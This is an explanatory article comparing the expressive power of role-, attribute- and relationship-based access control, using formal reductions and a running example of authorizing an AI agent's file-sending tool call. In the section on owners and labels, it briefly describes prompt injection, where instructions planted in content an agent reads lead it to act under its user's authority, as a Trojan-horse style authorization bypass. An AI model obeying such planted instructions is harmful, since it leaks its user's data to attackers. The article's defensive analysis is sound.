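# The Expressive Power of Role-, Attribute- and Relationship-Based Access Control, and What It Means for AI Agents' Tool Calls

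## What are role-, attribute- and relationship-based access control?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines what users and programs may do. When one of them tries to read a file, change a record or call a service, the system checks the attempt against rules and allows or blocks it. An access control model is a formal scheme for writing those rules and storing the facts they depend on. Researchers have proposed dozens of models since the late 1960s. Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu wrote in *A Unified Attribute-Based Access Control Model Covering DAC, MAC and RBAC* that only three had succeeded in practice by 2012: discretionary control, where owners grant access to what they own; mandatory control, where a central authority puts ordered security labels on people and data; and role-based access control (RBAC), where people get permissions through their jobs. Two newer families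 compete with these. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) bases decisions on properties of the user, resource, action and circumstances, and relationship-based access control (ReBAC) bases them on chains of relationships between user and resource.

The models differ in what their rules can refer to. This difference now matters for AI agents, which act for people by calling software tools, because some component must decide which calls to allow.

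### From a request to a decision

An access request is a question, answered true or false, of the form "may this principal perform this action on this resource, in this context?" The principal is the user, program or AI agent on whose authority the request is made. Industry formats have the same structure. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) requires a subject, an action and a resource in every request and allows an optional context, such as the time of day. The action can also have parameters. In one of the document's examples, the action is extending a library loan and the parameter is a period of two weeks.

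That answer depends on the policy and the protection state. The policy is the set of rules for allowing or refusing requests. The protection state is all the stored data that decisions depend on at one moment, including role assignments, attribute values and relationships. For example, the rule "Analysts may send files" is part of the policy, while the fact that Ana is an analyst is part of the state. When Ana changes jobs, an administrator edits the state without changing the policy.

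Models differ in what they treat as policy and what they treat as data. Lampson's access matrix, the ancestor of most later models, has a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the actions that the subject may perform on the object. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati's *Access Control* treats the whole matrix as state, so nearly everything an administrator would call "our policy" is data. In Fong's *Relationship-Based Access Control* (2011), each resource has a policy that stays fixed for the life of the system, and only the relationships change. Comparing two models therefore requires first deciding what counts as data, which is one reason why "as expressive as" needs a formal definition.

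Deciding is also separate from enforcing. A policy decision point computes the answer, and a policy enforcement point acts on it. Under the API of Gazitt and colleagues, a request that gets the answer "false" must not proceed, but the decision point cannot block it. Older literature uses the term "reference monitor" for a trusted component that intercepts every request. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati require it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to verify. Theorems about expressive power concern only the decision, so even a very expressive policy language cannot protect a firm's mail server if an agent can reach it without going through the enforcement point.

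### An agent that wants to send a file

A tool call is a structured request by an AI agent to run a named function with given arguments. The Model Context Protocol is a common format for such requests. A sample request on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) includes the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and the argument "otters". Software outside the model runs the function and returns the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts low-risk reads as tool calls too, since they also need authorization. It cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The protocol's tools specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a human be able to deny any call. If software decides instead, it can treat the call as an access request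 and apply a policy.

Suppose that an agent working for Ana, an analyst, asks to call send_file(document 17, recipient at a partner firm). The action is send_file, with the recipient as a parameter, and the resource is document 17. The principal is less obvious, because the agent makes the call and may hold the credentials. For Surapani and colleagues a valid credential does not settle the matter; what counts is whether the right principal has authorized this specific action, within the scope of what that person delegated. In this example the authority is Ana's. Four policies apply:

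- **P1.** Analysts may use the tool.
- **P2.** The document's sensitivity must not exceed Ana's clearance, and the recipient's domain must be on the approved list.
- **P3.** The document must lie, at any folder depth, in a folder that one of Ana's teams owns.
- **P4.** The agent may send nothing outside after it has read a confidential file.

Suppose Ana's clearance is "confidential" and document 17 is "internal", one level lower. The partner firm's domain is on the list. The document is in the folder Drafts, which is inside Bids, which is inside Clients. Ana belongs to the sales team, which owns Clients. P1, P2 and P3 then all allow the call. Whether P4 allows it depends on what the agent read earlier.

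### Owners and labels

Discretionary access control lets the owner of a resource decide who else may use it. Anyone who has shared an online document with a colleague by name has used it. In the version that Jin and colleagues formalize, each object o carries a list of readers, and the rule for a user u (with "iff" for "if and only if" and ∈ for "is a member of") is:

```
may_read(u, o)         iff  u ∈ readers(o)
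may_change_list(u, o)  iff  u = owner(o)
```

The check's weakness is that it treats a program as if it were the user who started it. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati illustrate this with Vicky, a manager who owns a secret file of product plans, and John, a subordinate who wants it. John creates a file and gives Vicky permission to write to it. He then hides two operations in an application Vicky uses, so that it reads the plans and writes them to his file. When Vicky runs the application, the check allows both operations because she has the right to perform them, and John gets the plans. An agent acting for Ana is in the same position as that application, and Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection (instructions planted in content that an agent reads) as this kind of authorization bypass.

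Mandatory access control closes the gap with labels that individual users cannot override. A label has a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and a set of subject areas. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its areas include all of the other's. Some pairs are incomparable: a Top Secret clearance for nuclear matters does not dominate a Secret label for army matters. If s is the running program (the "subject") and ≤ means "is dominated by", the two classic rules, which Bell and LaPadula formulated first, are:

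```
may_read(s, o)   iff  label(o) ≤ label(s)
may_write(s, o)  iff  label(s) ≤ label(o)
```

For example, a clerk with a Secret clearance can open Confidential papers but not Top Secret ones. Vicky's case shows why the write rule is needed. Suppose the plans are labelled Secret and John's file Unclassified. The system stops the application from writing to John's file if it runs at Secret, and from reading the plans if it runs at Unclassified. Either way the theft fails without anyone having to inspect the application.

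The first half of P2 is the mandatory read rule applied to Ana. The second half, the list of approved domains, has no obvious place in an ordering of labels.

### Roles

In RBAC an administrator gives permissions to roles and roles to users, and users hold permissions only by way of their roles. The usual reference is Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. They argue that a role is more stable than the people in it, since an organization's functions change less often than its staff. Their model has four sets (users, roles, permissions and sessions) and two central tables: UA, which pairs users with roles, and PA, which pairs permissions with roles. Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of its juniors. In a session, a user switches on some of the roles available to them. For a session s and a permission p, with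 r′ ≥ r meaning that r′ is senior to r or the same role:

```
active(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r′) ∈ UA for some r′ ≥ r }
may(s, p)  iff  (p, r″) ∈ PA for some r″ ≤ r, with r ∈ active(s)
```

In the standard hospital example, "primary-care physician" is senior to "physician", which is senior to "health-care provider", so a doctor in the top role also has the permissions of the other two. The doctor can also open a session with only the lowest role active, which limits the damage from a mistake because fewer permissions are available. Sandhu and colleagues also allow constraints, such as a rule that nobody may be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager.

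RBAC is the most direct way to write P1. The administrator only has to add the pair (send_file, analyst) to PA. When Ana stops being an analyst, the administrator removes her permission by deleting one pair from UA. Sessions also suit agents, because Ana could open one for the agent with only the analyst role active. The 1996 article mentions that the notion of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents", though for simplicity it sticks to human beings.

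### Attributes

An attribute is a named property with a value. Jin and colleagues define it as a function that takes an entity, such as a user or a file, and returns either one value or a set of values. In ABAC the decision depends on a condition over such values. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a working definition, by Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, that covers attributes of the subject and the object, conditions in the environment such as time or threat level, and policies written in terms of all these. For subject s, action a, object o and environment e, the general rule and one instance of it, adapted from the guide, are:

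```
may(s, a, o, e)  iff  condition_a(s, o, e) is true
condition_view = job(s) = nurse practitioner ∧ dept(s) = cardiology ∧ type(o) = heart-patient record
```

A new nurse practitioner who joins cardiology can open the records as soon as someone enters those two values, and nobody has to edit the rule or the records.

ABAC expresses P2 most directly: sensitivity(document) ≤ clearance(user) ∧ domain(recipient) ∈ approved. Because the rule compares one attribute with another, a single line covers every employee and every document. Hu and colleagues warn that an administrator who forces decisions with several factors into RBAC ends up creating many small, ad hoc roles, a problem known as role explosion. Their warning concerns convenience and size, which is a separate question from whether roles can reproduce P2 at all. The guide separately describes access lists and RBAC as "in some ways special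 cases" of ABAC, with identity and role as the attributes. ABAC is flexible, but Jin and colleagues expect designing a good set of attributes to be harder than designing roles, which is already hard.

### Relationships

ReBAC grew out of social networks, where a user might share a photo album with friends of friends. Fong, who credits the term to Gates, uses logic to explain the step from roles to relationships. A role is a property of one person, such as being an analyst, while a relationship holds between two people. Properties of single users allow little more than Boolean combinations, but relationships can also be composed, so "friend" followed by "friend" yields a new relationship. Designers of RBAC systems had already needed to express relationships, so they invented parameterized roles such as manager(john), which Fong interprets as really a relationship between two people.

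In Fong's model the system stores a graph G whose nodes are users and whose labelled edges are relationships. Each resource r has an owner and a test P_r, which takes the owner, the person asking (v) and the graph:

```
may(v, r)  iff  P_r(owner(r), v, G) is true
P_album(u, v, G)  iff  friend(u, w) and friend(w, v) hold in G for some w
```

In relationship-based access control, the owner of a resource is the person with whom the requester must have the required relationship. Unlike in discretionary control, the owner need not be the one who sets the policy. In Fong's medical case study, the patient owns the record. When Bob, a patient, consents to treatment by Zoe, a general practitioner, the system adds an edge from Bob to Zoe, which lets Zoe read his record.

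P3 is a condition on a path, and ReBAC is the most direct way to write it. In the example, the path runs from Ana to the sales team (member of), from the team to Clients (owns), and then through Bids and Drafts to document 17 (contains, three times). If a colleague moves Drafts into another team's folder, the access decision for document 17 can change even though the document's own data and Ana's stay the same. It is still open whether attributes or roles could achieve the same effect, perhaps with a lot of copying. P4 fits none of the rules given so far because it depends on earlier events. In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues placed control over sequences of operations outside RBAC.

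### Families, not single models

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) complained that vendors were building RBAC features "without general agreement" on which features belonged. A NIST bulletin (2014) made the same complaint about ABAC in almost the same sentence. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, the 2001 paper, gave RBAC a reference model with a required core and optional parts for hierarchies and separation of duties, though it still called treating RBAC as a single model "unrealistic". ABAC and ReBAC have no single agreed definition.

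Definitions of ABAC differ in ways that affect the running example. Hu and colleagues include the environment, while Jin and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their model, ABACα, which has attributes only for users, subjects and objects. The recipient of a message is none of these, so the second half of P2 doesn't fit naturally into ABACα unless someone models the outgoing message as an object. Definitions of ReBAC vary just as much. Fong's 2011 graph contains only users, so it leaves out the folders in P3. By contrast, *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) gives as its example of a ReBAC condition that the user owns the folder containing the requested object. Its framework covers both ABAC and ReBAC by treating every condition as a black box that is true or false, so its results concern how rules combine conditions,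 not what a condition can test.

Hu and colleagues write that ABAC policies are "limited only by the computational language and the richness of the available attributes". Most of the theory is about these limits. A claim such as "ABAC can express ReBAC" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the attributes, the graph and the permitted conditions. Each theorem therefore holds for the particular versions of the models defined in its paper.

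## What does it mean for one access control model to be as expressive as another?

A theorem about expressive power also depends on how it defines "as expressive as". Researchers have used three kinds of comparison that are easy to confuse. In a static comparison, one model matches another if it can allow exactly the same sets of access requests. In a dynamic comparison, it must also keep matching as people add and remove permissions. In a practical comparison, one model matches another if an engineer can use a working implementation of the first to provide the second.

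Static results are the easiest to get. One, in *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), is that any combination of an access matrix with security labels and the read and write rules of mandatory control has an equivalent plain access control model. The construction turns each security level into an extra action, that of accessing the level. For P2, Ana's clearance would become a few more entries in her row of the matrix. The equivalence does not cover who may change those entries or what happens when they change.

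That omission can hide important differences between schemes. Tripunitara and Li, in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, give the example of two schemes that both store an access matrix, one by Graham and Denning and one by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (HRU). If we compare only their states, we find no difference. But Graham and Denning allow only a few fixed ways of passing on rights, while HRU lets the designer write arbitrary commands. As a result, an algorithm can quickly decide whether a right may leak in Graham and Denning's scheme, but no algorithm can decide this for every HRU system.

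### States, queries and rules for change

Tripunitara and Li therefore treat an access control scheme as a machine that moves between protection states. A scheme has four parts, ⟨Γ, Q, ⊢, Ψ⟩:

```
Γ   the set of possible protection states
Q   the queries, each true or false in a given state
⊢   entailment: γ ⊢ q means that query q is true in state γ
Ψ   the transition rules; each rule ψ fixes which changes of state can occur
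```

A system is one current state γ with one rule ψ, and a model is a set of schemes. Access requests are queries, but the designer of a scheme can include other queries, such as whether everyone with access to a file is an employee. Two schemes with the same states but different queries count as different schemes.

The HRU scheme, from 1976, fits this form. Its states are access matrices, and its basic query is whether a right r is in the cell for subject s and object o. A transition rule is a set of commands. Each command can test whether certain rights are present and then carries out a sequence of primitive operations, of which there are six: enter or delete a right, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. This command lets a file's owner give someone else read access:

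```
command grantRead(u1, u2, f)
  if own ∈ M[u1, f]
  then enter read into M[u2, f]
```

### Questions about the future

Given a starting state and a rule for changing it, security analysis determines whether a query is possible, meaning true in at least one reachable state, or necessary, meaning true in all of them. Whether Ben could ever read document 17 is a question of possibility, the classic safety question, while whether Ana will always be able to read it is a question of necessity. Compositional security analysis extends both to logical combinations of queries, such as whether one person could ever hold the permissions of purchasing manager and accounts payable manager at the same time.

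To compare scheme A with scheme B, Tripunitara and Li use a mapping that translates each state and rule of A into a state and rule of B, and each query of A into a single query of B. The mapping is a reduction if, for every reachable state on either side and every query, the query has the same answer in some reachable state on the other side, which may differ from query to query. It is a state-matching reduction if, for every reachable state on either side, a single reachable state on the other side has the same answers to all queries.

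Reductions turn out to be exactly the mappings that preserve whether each single query is possible or necessary, and state-matching reductions are exactly those that also do so for combinations of queries. Preserving combinations requires every reachable state in one system to have a reachable counterpart in the other that agrees with it on every query. If some state had no such counterpart, a formula recording its answers to all the queries would be possible in its own system and impossible in the other. That formula may be infinitely long, and Tripunitara and Li concede that the stricter condition may be more than necessary if one only cares about finite formulas.

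A small example shows that the two notions differ. In scheme A, document 17 has exactly one owner, Ana or Ben, and the owner can transfer ownership to the other in one step, so A has two states. Scheme B keeps a list of owners, and an administrator adds or removes one name at a time. Each query in A maps to the same query in B.

| Owners of document 17 | "Ana owns it" | "Ben owns it" | Reachable in A | Reachable in B |
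|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | true | false | yes | yes |
| Ben | false | true | yes | yes |
| nobody | false | false | no | yes |
| both | true | true | no | yes |

In both schemes, it is possible but not necessary that Ana owns the document, and the same is true of Ben. Each query taken separately therefore has the same answer in both schemes, so the mapping is a reduction. But a state in which neither of them owns the document is possible only in B, so the mapping is not a state-matching reduction. Whether this difference matters depends on the rest of the system. For example, if the firm's software alerts the owner whenever an agent sends the document out, then under B an agent can send it while it has no owner, and nobody will be alerted.

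### Why a working implementation proves little

Much of the older work on roles relied on the practical comparison. Osborn, Sandhu and Munawer, for instance, valued a simulation of label-based control in RBAC because it meant that the same trusted software could enforce both. Tripunitara and Li call this the implementation paradigm. The older papers did not define a simulation precisely, so Tripunitara and Li tried to. On their reading, B can implement A if a program called the simulator can sit in front of an implementation of B and offer exactly A's interface. A simulator could meet this definition by storing all of A's state itself and ignoring B, so they consider letting it use only a fixed amount of memory of its own.

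Even with that limit, the test is too easy, because the simulator can do nearly all the computation and use the other system for little more than storage. Tripunitara and Li simulate RBAC this way in strict discretionary access control, where only an object's owner can grant rights to it and ownership can't be transferred. The matrix has a subject for every user and role, an object for every permission, and a special subject, admin, that owns everything. To put Ana in the analyst role, the simulator has admin enter a right in the cell for Ana and "analyst". It then loops through the matrix, and wherever x has the right over y and y has it over z, admin gives x the right over z. When the loop ends, Ana has every permission of the role. When she leaves the role, the simulator clears the derived rights and computes them again.

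Munawer and Sandhu had earlier simulated a much more elaborate scheme, the augmented typed access matrix (ATAM), in RBAC. Together, the two simulations would make strict discretionary control as expressive as ATAM, even though the safety question is trivial for strict discretionary control and undecidable for ATAM. Such simulations can still be useful to an engineer who needs one, but this result shows that they are a poor measure of what a model can express.

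An obvious fix is to limit how many steps the simulator may take. HRU then cannot simulate RBAC, because one role assignment can give a user any number of permissions, while one HRU command enters rights in only a limited number of cells. But the extra work HRU does when permissions change leaves less to do when a request arrives. An HRU check reads a single cell, whereas a simple RBAC implementation may have to search through all of a user's roles. Tripunitara and Li see no good reason to count only one of these kinds of work, so instead of limiting steps, they require a simulation to preserve the answers to security questions.

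### Four results under the stricter test

In *Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, Tripunitara and Li (2004) announced three results that use these definitions, and their longer journal paper has a fourth.

Tripunitara and Li object that the claim that RBAC is more expressive than discretionary control is not well defined, because RBAC by itself specifies what a system stores but not who may change it. They therefore compared ARBAC97, a published set of administrative rules for roles, with a simple discretionary scheme in which subjects create objects, and an object's owner can destroy it, grant rights to it and transfer its ownership. There is a reduction from the discretionary scheme to ARBAC97, but no state-matching reduction. The reduction uses a role for each pair of an object and a right, so owning document 17 becomes membership of the role "document 17, own".

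The proof works like the example with Ana and Ben. In the discretionary scheme, transferring a document from Ana to Ben takes one step, which makes "Ana owns it" false and "Ben owns it" true. Every ARBAC97 operation either adds something, which can only turn answers from false to true, or removes something, which can only turn them from true to false, so no single step can do both. The RBAC system must therefore pass through a state that corresponds to the document having no owner or more than one. The discretionary scheme has no such state, because every object has exactly one owner. The argument holds whichever ARBAC97 queries a mapping uses, so a different mapping doesn't avoid the problem.

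It is debatable how much this should worry a designer, since a database that commits the removal and the addition together would never expose the intermediate state. ARBAC97 as formalized, however, has no such combined operation. Tripunitara and Li leave open whether some other sensible set of administrative rules would allow a state-matching reduction from this scheme to RBAC.

The result missing from the 2004 paper compares HRU with RT[ ], a small trust-management language. People had generally believed HRU to be very expressive, partly because it can simulate any Turing machine. In RT[ ], parties issue statements about who belongs to their roles, such as "B is a member of my role r" or "every member of B's role is a member of mine". A query can ask about a role's whole membership, such as "does A's role r have no members other than B₁?" While the role is empty, the answer is yes whichever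 name is put in place of B₁. A single new statement that B₁ is a member changes the answer to no for every name except B₁. One HRU command can make only a limited number of answers false, so if the list of names is long enough, the HRU system has to pass through a state in which some answers have changed and at least two are still yes. RT[ ] has no such state, so there is no state-matching reduction from RT[ ] to HRU. There is also none from HRU to RT[ ], because safety analysis is efficient in RT[ ] and undecidable in HRU, so neither scheme is as expressive as the other.

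The third result concerns tests for absent rights. In the typed access matrix (TAM), a typed version of HRU, a command can test only whether a right is present, while in ATAM it can also test whether a right is absent. Sandhu and Ganta had found the two equivalent under a weaker definition, using a simulation that may need arbitrarily many TAM commands for one ATAM command. Tripunitara and Li prove that no state-matching reduction from ATAM to TAM exists, and conclude that checking for absence adds expressive power.

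The proof of that conclusion relies on a difference in the queries each model allows. In Tripunitara and Li's comparison, ATAM also has queries about absent rights, and TAM does not. Creating a subject in ATAM makes "this right is absent" true for many cells at once, and a TAM command cannot make that many of its own queries true in one step. The conditions inside commands play no part in the proof, since its ATAM system has only two commands and neither tests a condition. Tripunitara and Li say it is an open question whether the difference in expressive power remains when TAM has the same queries.

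The remaining result is positive. The part of ARBAC97 that assigns users to roles and revokes those assignments has a state-matching reduction to RT[∩], provided that no precondition is negated and every assignable role is also revocable. RT[∩] is a relative of RT[ ] in which a statement can also refer to the overlap of two roles. The reduction turns each role into a role in the trust-management language and each assignment of a user into a pair of statements. Nontrivial pairs of schemes can therefore satisfy the strict definition.

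Neither kind of reduction preserves the order of past events. Tripunitara and Li imagine an auditor who wants to know whether Alice got write access to a sensitive file only after her husband had received privileged access. P4 has the same problem because it depends on what the agent has already read. Unless the protection state records that history, a reduction can preserve the answer to every query without preserving the history.

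### A lattice of definitions

Garrison and Lee (2015), in *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations*, break the competing definitions into their component properties. A simulation shows how an organization could use system T in place of system S. They call it implementable only if it has three deterministic functions: one turns each S state into a T state, one turns each S command into a sequence of T commands, and one answers each S query by inspecting the T state. A simulation must also define when two states correspond and restrict which states are reachable. Analysts can add further properties, and the combinations form a lattice, an ordering in which some are stricter than others and many are incomparable.

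The older definitions differ considerably. Besides the state-matching reduction, the table includes definitions by Sandhu with various co-authors, by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, and by Ammann, Lipton and Sandhu. It also includes "parameterized expressiveness", a basic definition by Hinrichs and co-authors to which analysts add the properties they need.

| Definition | Corresponding states must agree on | May T reach states with no counterpart in S? | Further requirement |
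|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhu and co-authors | access requests | yes | none |
| Chander, Dean and Mitchell | access requests | yes | access requests stay unchanged; commands translate without a look at the state |
| Parameterized expressiveness | all queries | yes | answers to S queries depend only on answers to T queries |
| State-matching reduction | all queries | no | each query translates into one query |
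| Ammann, Lipton and Sandhu | all stored sets and relations | no | access requests stay unchanged |

The definition in the first row is the weakest. The state-matching reduction is stricter than parameterized expressiveness, but it is incomparable with Chander's definition and with Ammann's, because in each pairing both definitions require something that the other does not. Two papers that use different definitions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models and both be correct.

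Other properties limit storage, the number of T commands per S command, who has to execute them, and which intermediate states are allowed. A "lock-step" simulation uses at most one T command for each S command, which rules out scheme B's two-step handover of document 17. A weaker property, which Garrison and Lee call non-contaminating, forbids intermediate states that combine accesses from before and after the change. It would not allow the document to have two owners during the handover, but would allow it to have none.

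Garrison (2015), in *Techniques for Application-Aware Suitability Analysis of Access Control Systems*, also questions the special status of the state-matching reduction. He defines three variants that differ only in how they handle a query of S. One leaves the query unchanged, one translates it into a logical formula over T's queries, and one answers it with a procedure that can inspect the whole T state. Each variant preserves compositional security analysis in a suitably adjusted sense, but several of Tripunitara and Li's conclusions fail under these variants.

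In the example, this can happen if a query may be translated into a formula. Suppose the mapping translates "Ben owns it" as "Ana does not own it". Exactly one of the two translated queries is then true in each of B's four states, so every state of B has a corresponding state in A and the mapping matches state for state. But the translation ignores B's own answer about Ben, so a program that queries B directly may get a different answer from one that uses the translation. Some of the definitions in the table rule out such translations when the queries are access requests, by requiring access requests to stay unchanged.

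### Expressive enough for what?

Garrison recommends choosing the properties based on the application. If a front end is the only way into the new system, T only needs to be able to match every state change S can make. If administrators can also use T's own commands, T must be unable to reach states that have no counterpart in S. If a component only needs to know whether Ana's agent may send document 17, S and T only need to agree on access requests. If an auditor also wants to check who belongs to the analyst role, S and T must agree on role-membership queries too.

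Hinrichs, Lee and colleagues, in *Foundations of Application-Sensitive Access Control Evaluation*, compare candidate schemes with a workload instead of with each other. The workload is a formal description of the states, queries and commands that an application needs, and a model of how people will use it. Analysts first find the schemes that can implement the workload while preserving chosen safety properties. They then simulate using those schemes and compare the burdens they impose, such as work for administrators. For the firm in the running example, the workload would include Ana changing jobs and a colleague moving Drafts to another team's folder, as well as the calls.

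In their case study of a group messaging system, discretionary access control, RBAC and GTRBAC (a variant of RBAC with features for handling time) all needed extensions before they could implement the workload. GTRBAC's temporal features did not make its implementation more efficient than RBAC's. Garrison argues that once two systems are both expressive enough for an application, there is little benefit in choosing the more expressive one, which may be slower, harder to write policies in and harder to reason about.

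### Checking a claim that "A subsumes B"

Someone who claims that model A subsumes model B is claiming that A can do whatever B can. These questions help to pin the claim down:

1. Which versions of A and B does the claim cover, and with which rules for changing the state? If it names no such rules, it is at most a static claim.
2. Which queries must keep their answers? They may be access requests only, or also questions such as who belongs to a role. Check that one side does not win merely because its authors gave it more queries.
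3. How does a query of B translate into A? It may stay the same, become another query or a formula, or go to a program that does most of the work itself.
4. Which answers about the future carry over: none, those about single queries, or those about combinations?
5. Can A reach states that have no counterpart in B, and who has access to the commands that lead there?
6. How many steps in A replace one step in B, who must carry them out, and what would a request that arrives halfway through get as an answer?
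7. How much larger do the policy and the stored state become?
8. Does the application need anything that A can express and B cannot?

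## Can attributes reproduce discretionary, mandatory and role-based control, and what do hybrids add?

Attributes can largely reproduce all three if the model also controls who may set them. Jin and colleagues designed ABACα to have just enough features for this. They defined each type of control narrowly, with discretionary control as owner-controlled access lists, mandatory control as ordered labels that never change, and role-based control as sessions with flat or hierarchical roles.

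### How ABACα works

ABACα has users, subjects and objects. A subject is a program or session that a user starts, and the function SubCreator returns that user. An agent working for Ana would be a subject whose creator is Ana. Users, subjects and objects each have their own attributes, which are either atomic (one value, such as a clearance) or set-valued (such as a user's roles). Every attribute takes its values from a finite range, which may be partially ordered. *Attribute-Based Access Control Models and Implementation in Cloud Infrastructure as a Service* (Jin, 2014) allows the range to consist of users but not of subjects or objects, because the number of subjects and objects can grow without limit. A document can therefore have its owner as an attribute value, but not its folder.

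Each permission p has one rule, Authorization_p(s, o), which is true or false for a subject s and an object o. The rule can compare their attributes using =, <, ≤, ∈ and ⊆, join comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and apply "for some" or "for all" to the members of a set. It can't contain constants, so instead of testing "role = analyst", it has to compare the subject's role with an object attribute whose value is "analyst".

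Three more rules govern changes to attributes:

```
ConstrSub(u, s, new values)      may user u give subject s these values?
ConstrObj(s, o, new values)      may subject s create object o with these values?
ConstrObjMod(s, o, new values)   may subject s change o's values to these?
```

Administrators set users' attributes under rules that ABACα does not specify. When they change a user's attributes, the system ends all of that user's subjects, so Ana's agent would stop if her clearance changed while it was working. Jin also discusses less disruptive options, such as letting a running subject finish its task.

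### The three configurations

In these formulas, a prime marks a proposed new value. For discretionary control, the access lists are attributes of the object:

```
read:          SubCreator(s) ∈ reader(o)
write:         SubCreator(s) ∈ writer(o)
ConstrSub:     true
ConstrObj:     createdby′ = SubCreator(s)
ConstrObjMod:  createdby(o) = SubCreator(s)
```

For mandatory control, users, subjects and objects each have one label from the same ordered set:

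```
read:          sensitivity(o) ≤ sclearance(s)
write:         sclearance(s) ≤ sensitivity(o)     (strict version: = instead of ≤)
ConstrSub:     sclearance′ ≤ uclearance(u)
ConstrObj:     sclearance(s) ≤ sensitivity′
ConstrObjMod:  false
```

For hierarchical roles, users and subjects have sets of roles, and each object lists the roles that may read it and those that may write to it:

```
read:          r2 ≤ r1 for some r1 ∈ srole(s) and some r2 ∈ rrole(o)
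write:         the same, with wrole(o)
ConstrSub:     for all r1 ∈ srole′ there is an r2 ∈ urole(u) with r1 ≤ r2
ConstrObj:     false
ConstrObjMod:  false
```

For flat roles, = replaces ≤. Suppose Ana's agent asks to read document 17, which it must do before sending the document. The table also gives the result of a request to write to it.

| Configuration | Stored values | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
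| Discretionary | reader = {Ana, Ben}; writer = {Ben} | allowed: Ana is in the list | refused |
| Mandatory | agent: confidential; document: internal | allowed: internal ≤ confidential | refused: the agent's label is too high |
| Role-based | agent: {analyst}; rrole = {employee}; wrole = {manager} | allowed: analyst is senior to employee | refused |

The role-based configuration stores each role's permissions on the objects, with one attribute for each kind of permission. Expressing P1 would mean making the tool an object with a list of the roles that may call it. Because both object rules are false, no subject can edit these lists, so each role's permissions stay fixed.

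### Rules for changing attributes

The read and write rules cannot enforce any of the three models by themselves. Without ConstrSub, Ana could start her agent with the highest label in the system in the mandatory configuration, or activate any role in the role-based one. Without ConstrObjMod in the discretionary configuration, John could add himself to the readers of Vicky's product plans.

Small differences in these rules change what an owner can do. The 2012 discretionary configuration lets an owner change every attribute of an object, including createdby, and so transfer ownership to someone else. The 2014 version adds the condition createdby′ = createdby(o), because Jin's definition of discretionary control there forbids such transfers.

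The mandatory configuration has a more serious gap. A running subject's label is supposed to stay fixed, but ABACα applies the same rule, ConstrSub, when a user creates a subject and when the user changes it later. ConstrSub checks only the proposed label against the user's clearance. Read literally, it lets Ana start her agent at "confidential" and have it read a confidential file, then lower its label to "public" and have it copy the contents into a public file. A designer can prevent this by leaving out the operation that changes a subject's attributes or by extending ABACα with a separate rule for later changes.

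### What the proofs cover

The 2012 paper presents the configurations without proving equivalence. Jin later proved it for flat roles, with state-matching reductions in both directions between RBAC and the corresponding configuration of ABACα, so the simulation is strict in the dynamic sense for this case. ABACα represents a session's active roles as the value of srole(s) and can replace the whole set in one change, while RBAC has to activate and deactivate roles one at a time. Every subset of a user's roles is a legal value of srole(s), so each intermediate state has a counterpart in ABACα, unlike the intermediate states in the transfer of ownership under ARBAC97.

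The theorem covers only state changes in which users open or close sessions and activate or deactivate roles, not those in which administrators assign roles. Its queries test whether a role is active, not whether a session may read a given document. However, the mapping copies the roles' permissions unchanged, so answers to access requests should also agree. The theorem applies to only one configuration of ABACα, so the full model could still be more expressive than RBAC.

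Jin writes that proofs for the other models would be similar, but doesn't give them. A proof for mandatory control would first have to deal with the changeable labels. Jin's definition of discretionary control lets an owner destroy an object, but ABACα's list of operations doesn't include one for destroying objects.

ABACα also leaves out parts of RBAC itself. Jin's larger model, ABACβ, covers many of them. Jin lists 34 models, nearly all of them published extensions of RBAC, and identifies five additions to ABACα they require.

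| Addition in ABACβ | Example of its use | Models that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Richer rule language, with constants | two conflicting roles may not be active in the same session | 34 |
| Context attributes | managers may edit salaries only in business hours | 21 |
| Attributes of attribute values | each role has a set of tasks, and permissions belong to tasks | 9 |
| Separate rule for changing a subject later | a user may activate one role only if another is already active | 3 |
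| Rules that refer to the user's other subjects | a session inherits roles from another session | 1 |

The fourth addition would also close the gap in the mandatory configuration. ABACβ still excludes rules about which roles an administrator may assign, such as a ban on ever giving one person two conflicting roles. It also excludes role delegation between users, as well as attributes that change as a result of access. P4 needs such an attribute to record that the agent has read a confidential file. ABACβ also has no obvious place for P2's recipient, since context attributes describe the whole system and each call may have a different recipient.

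Jin wrote out configurations for a sample of the 34 models but did not prove them equivalent to the models. Jin conjectures that ABACβ is the most general attribute model without changing attributes of this kind.

### Roles in place of labels and owners

Osborn, Sandhu and Munawer (2000) had earlier made a similar claim for roles in *Configuring Role-Based Access Control to Enforce Mandatory and Discretionary Access Control Policies*. A senior role can do at least as much as a junior one, whereas a higher label lets a program read more but write less. Osborn et al. therefore turn each label x into two roles, xR for reading and xW for writing. The read roles follow the order of the labels, and the write roles reverse it.

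Constraints require each user to have the read role for their clearance and the write role for the lowest label. That write role is senior to all the other write roles, so the user can activate any of them. But each session must have exactly one matching pair of read and write roles, yR and yW. The permissions to read and write a document go to the pair that matches its label.

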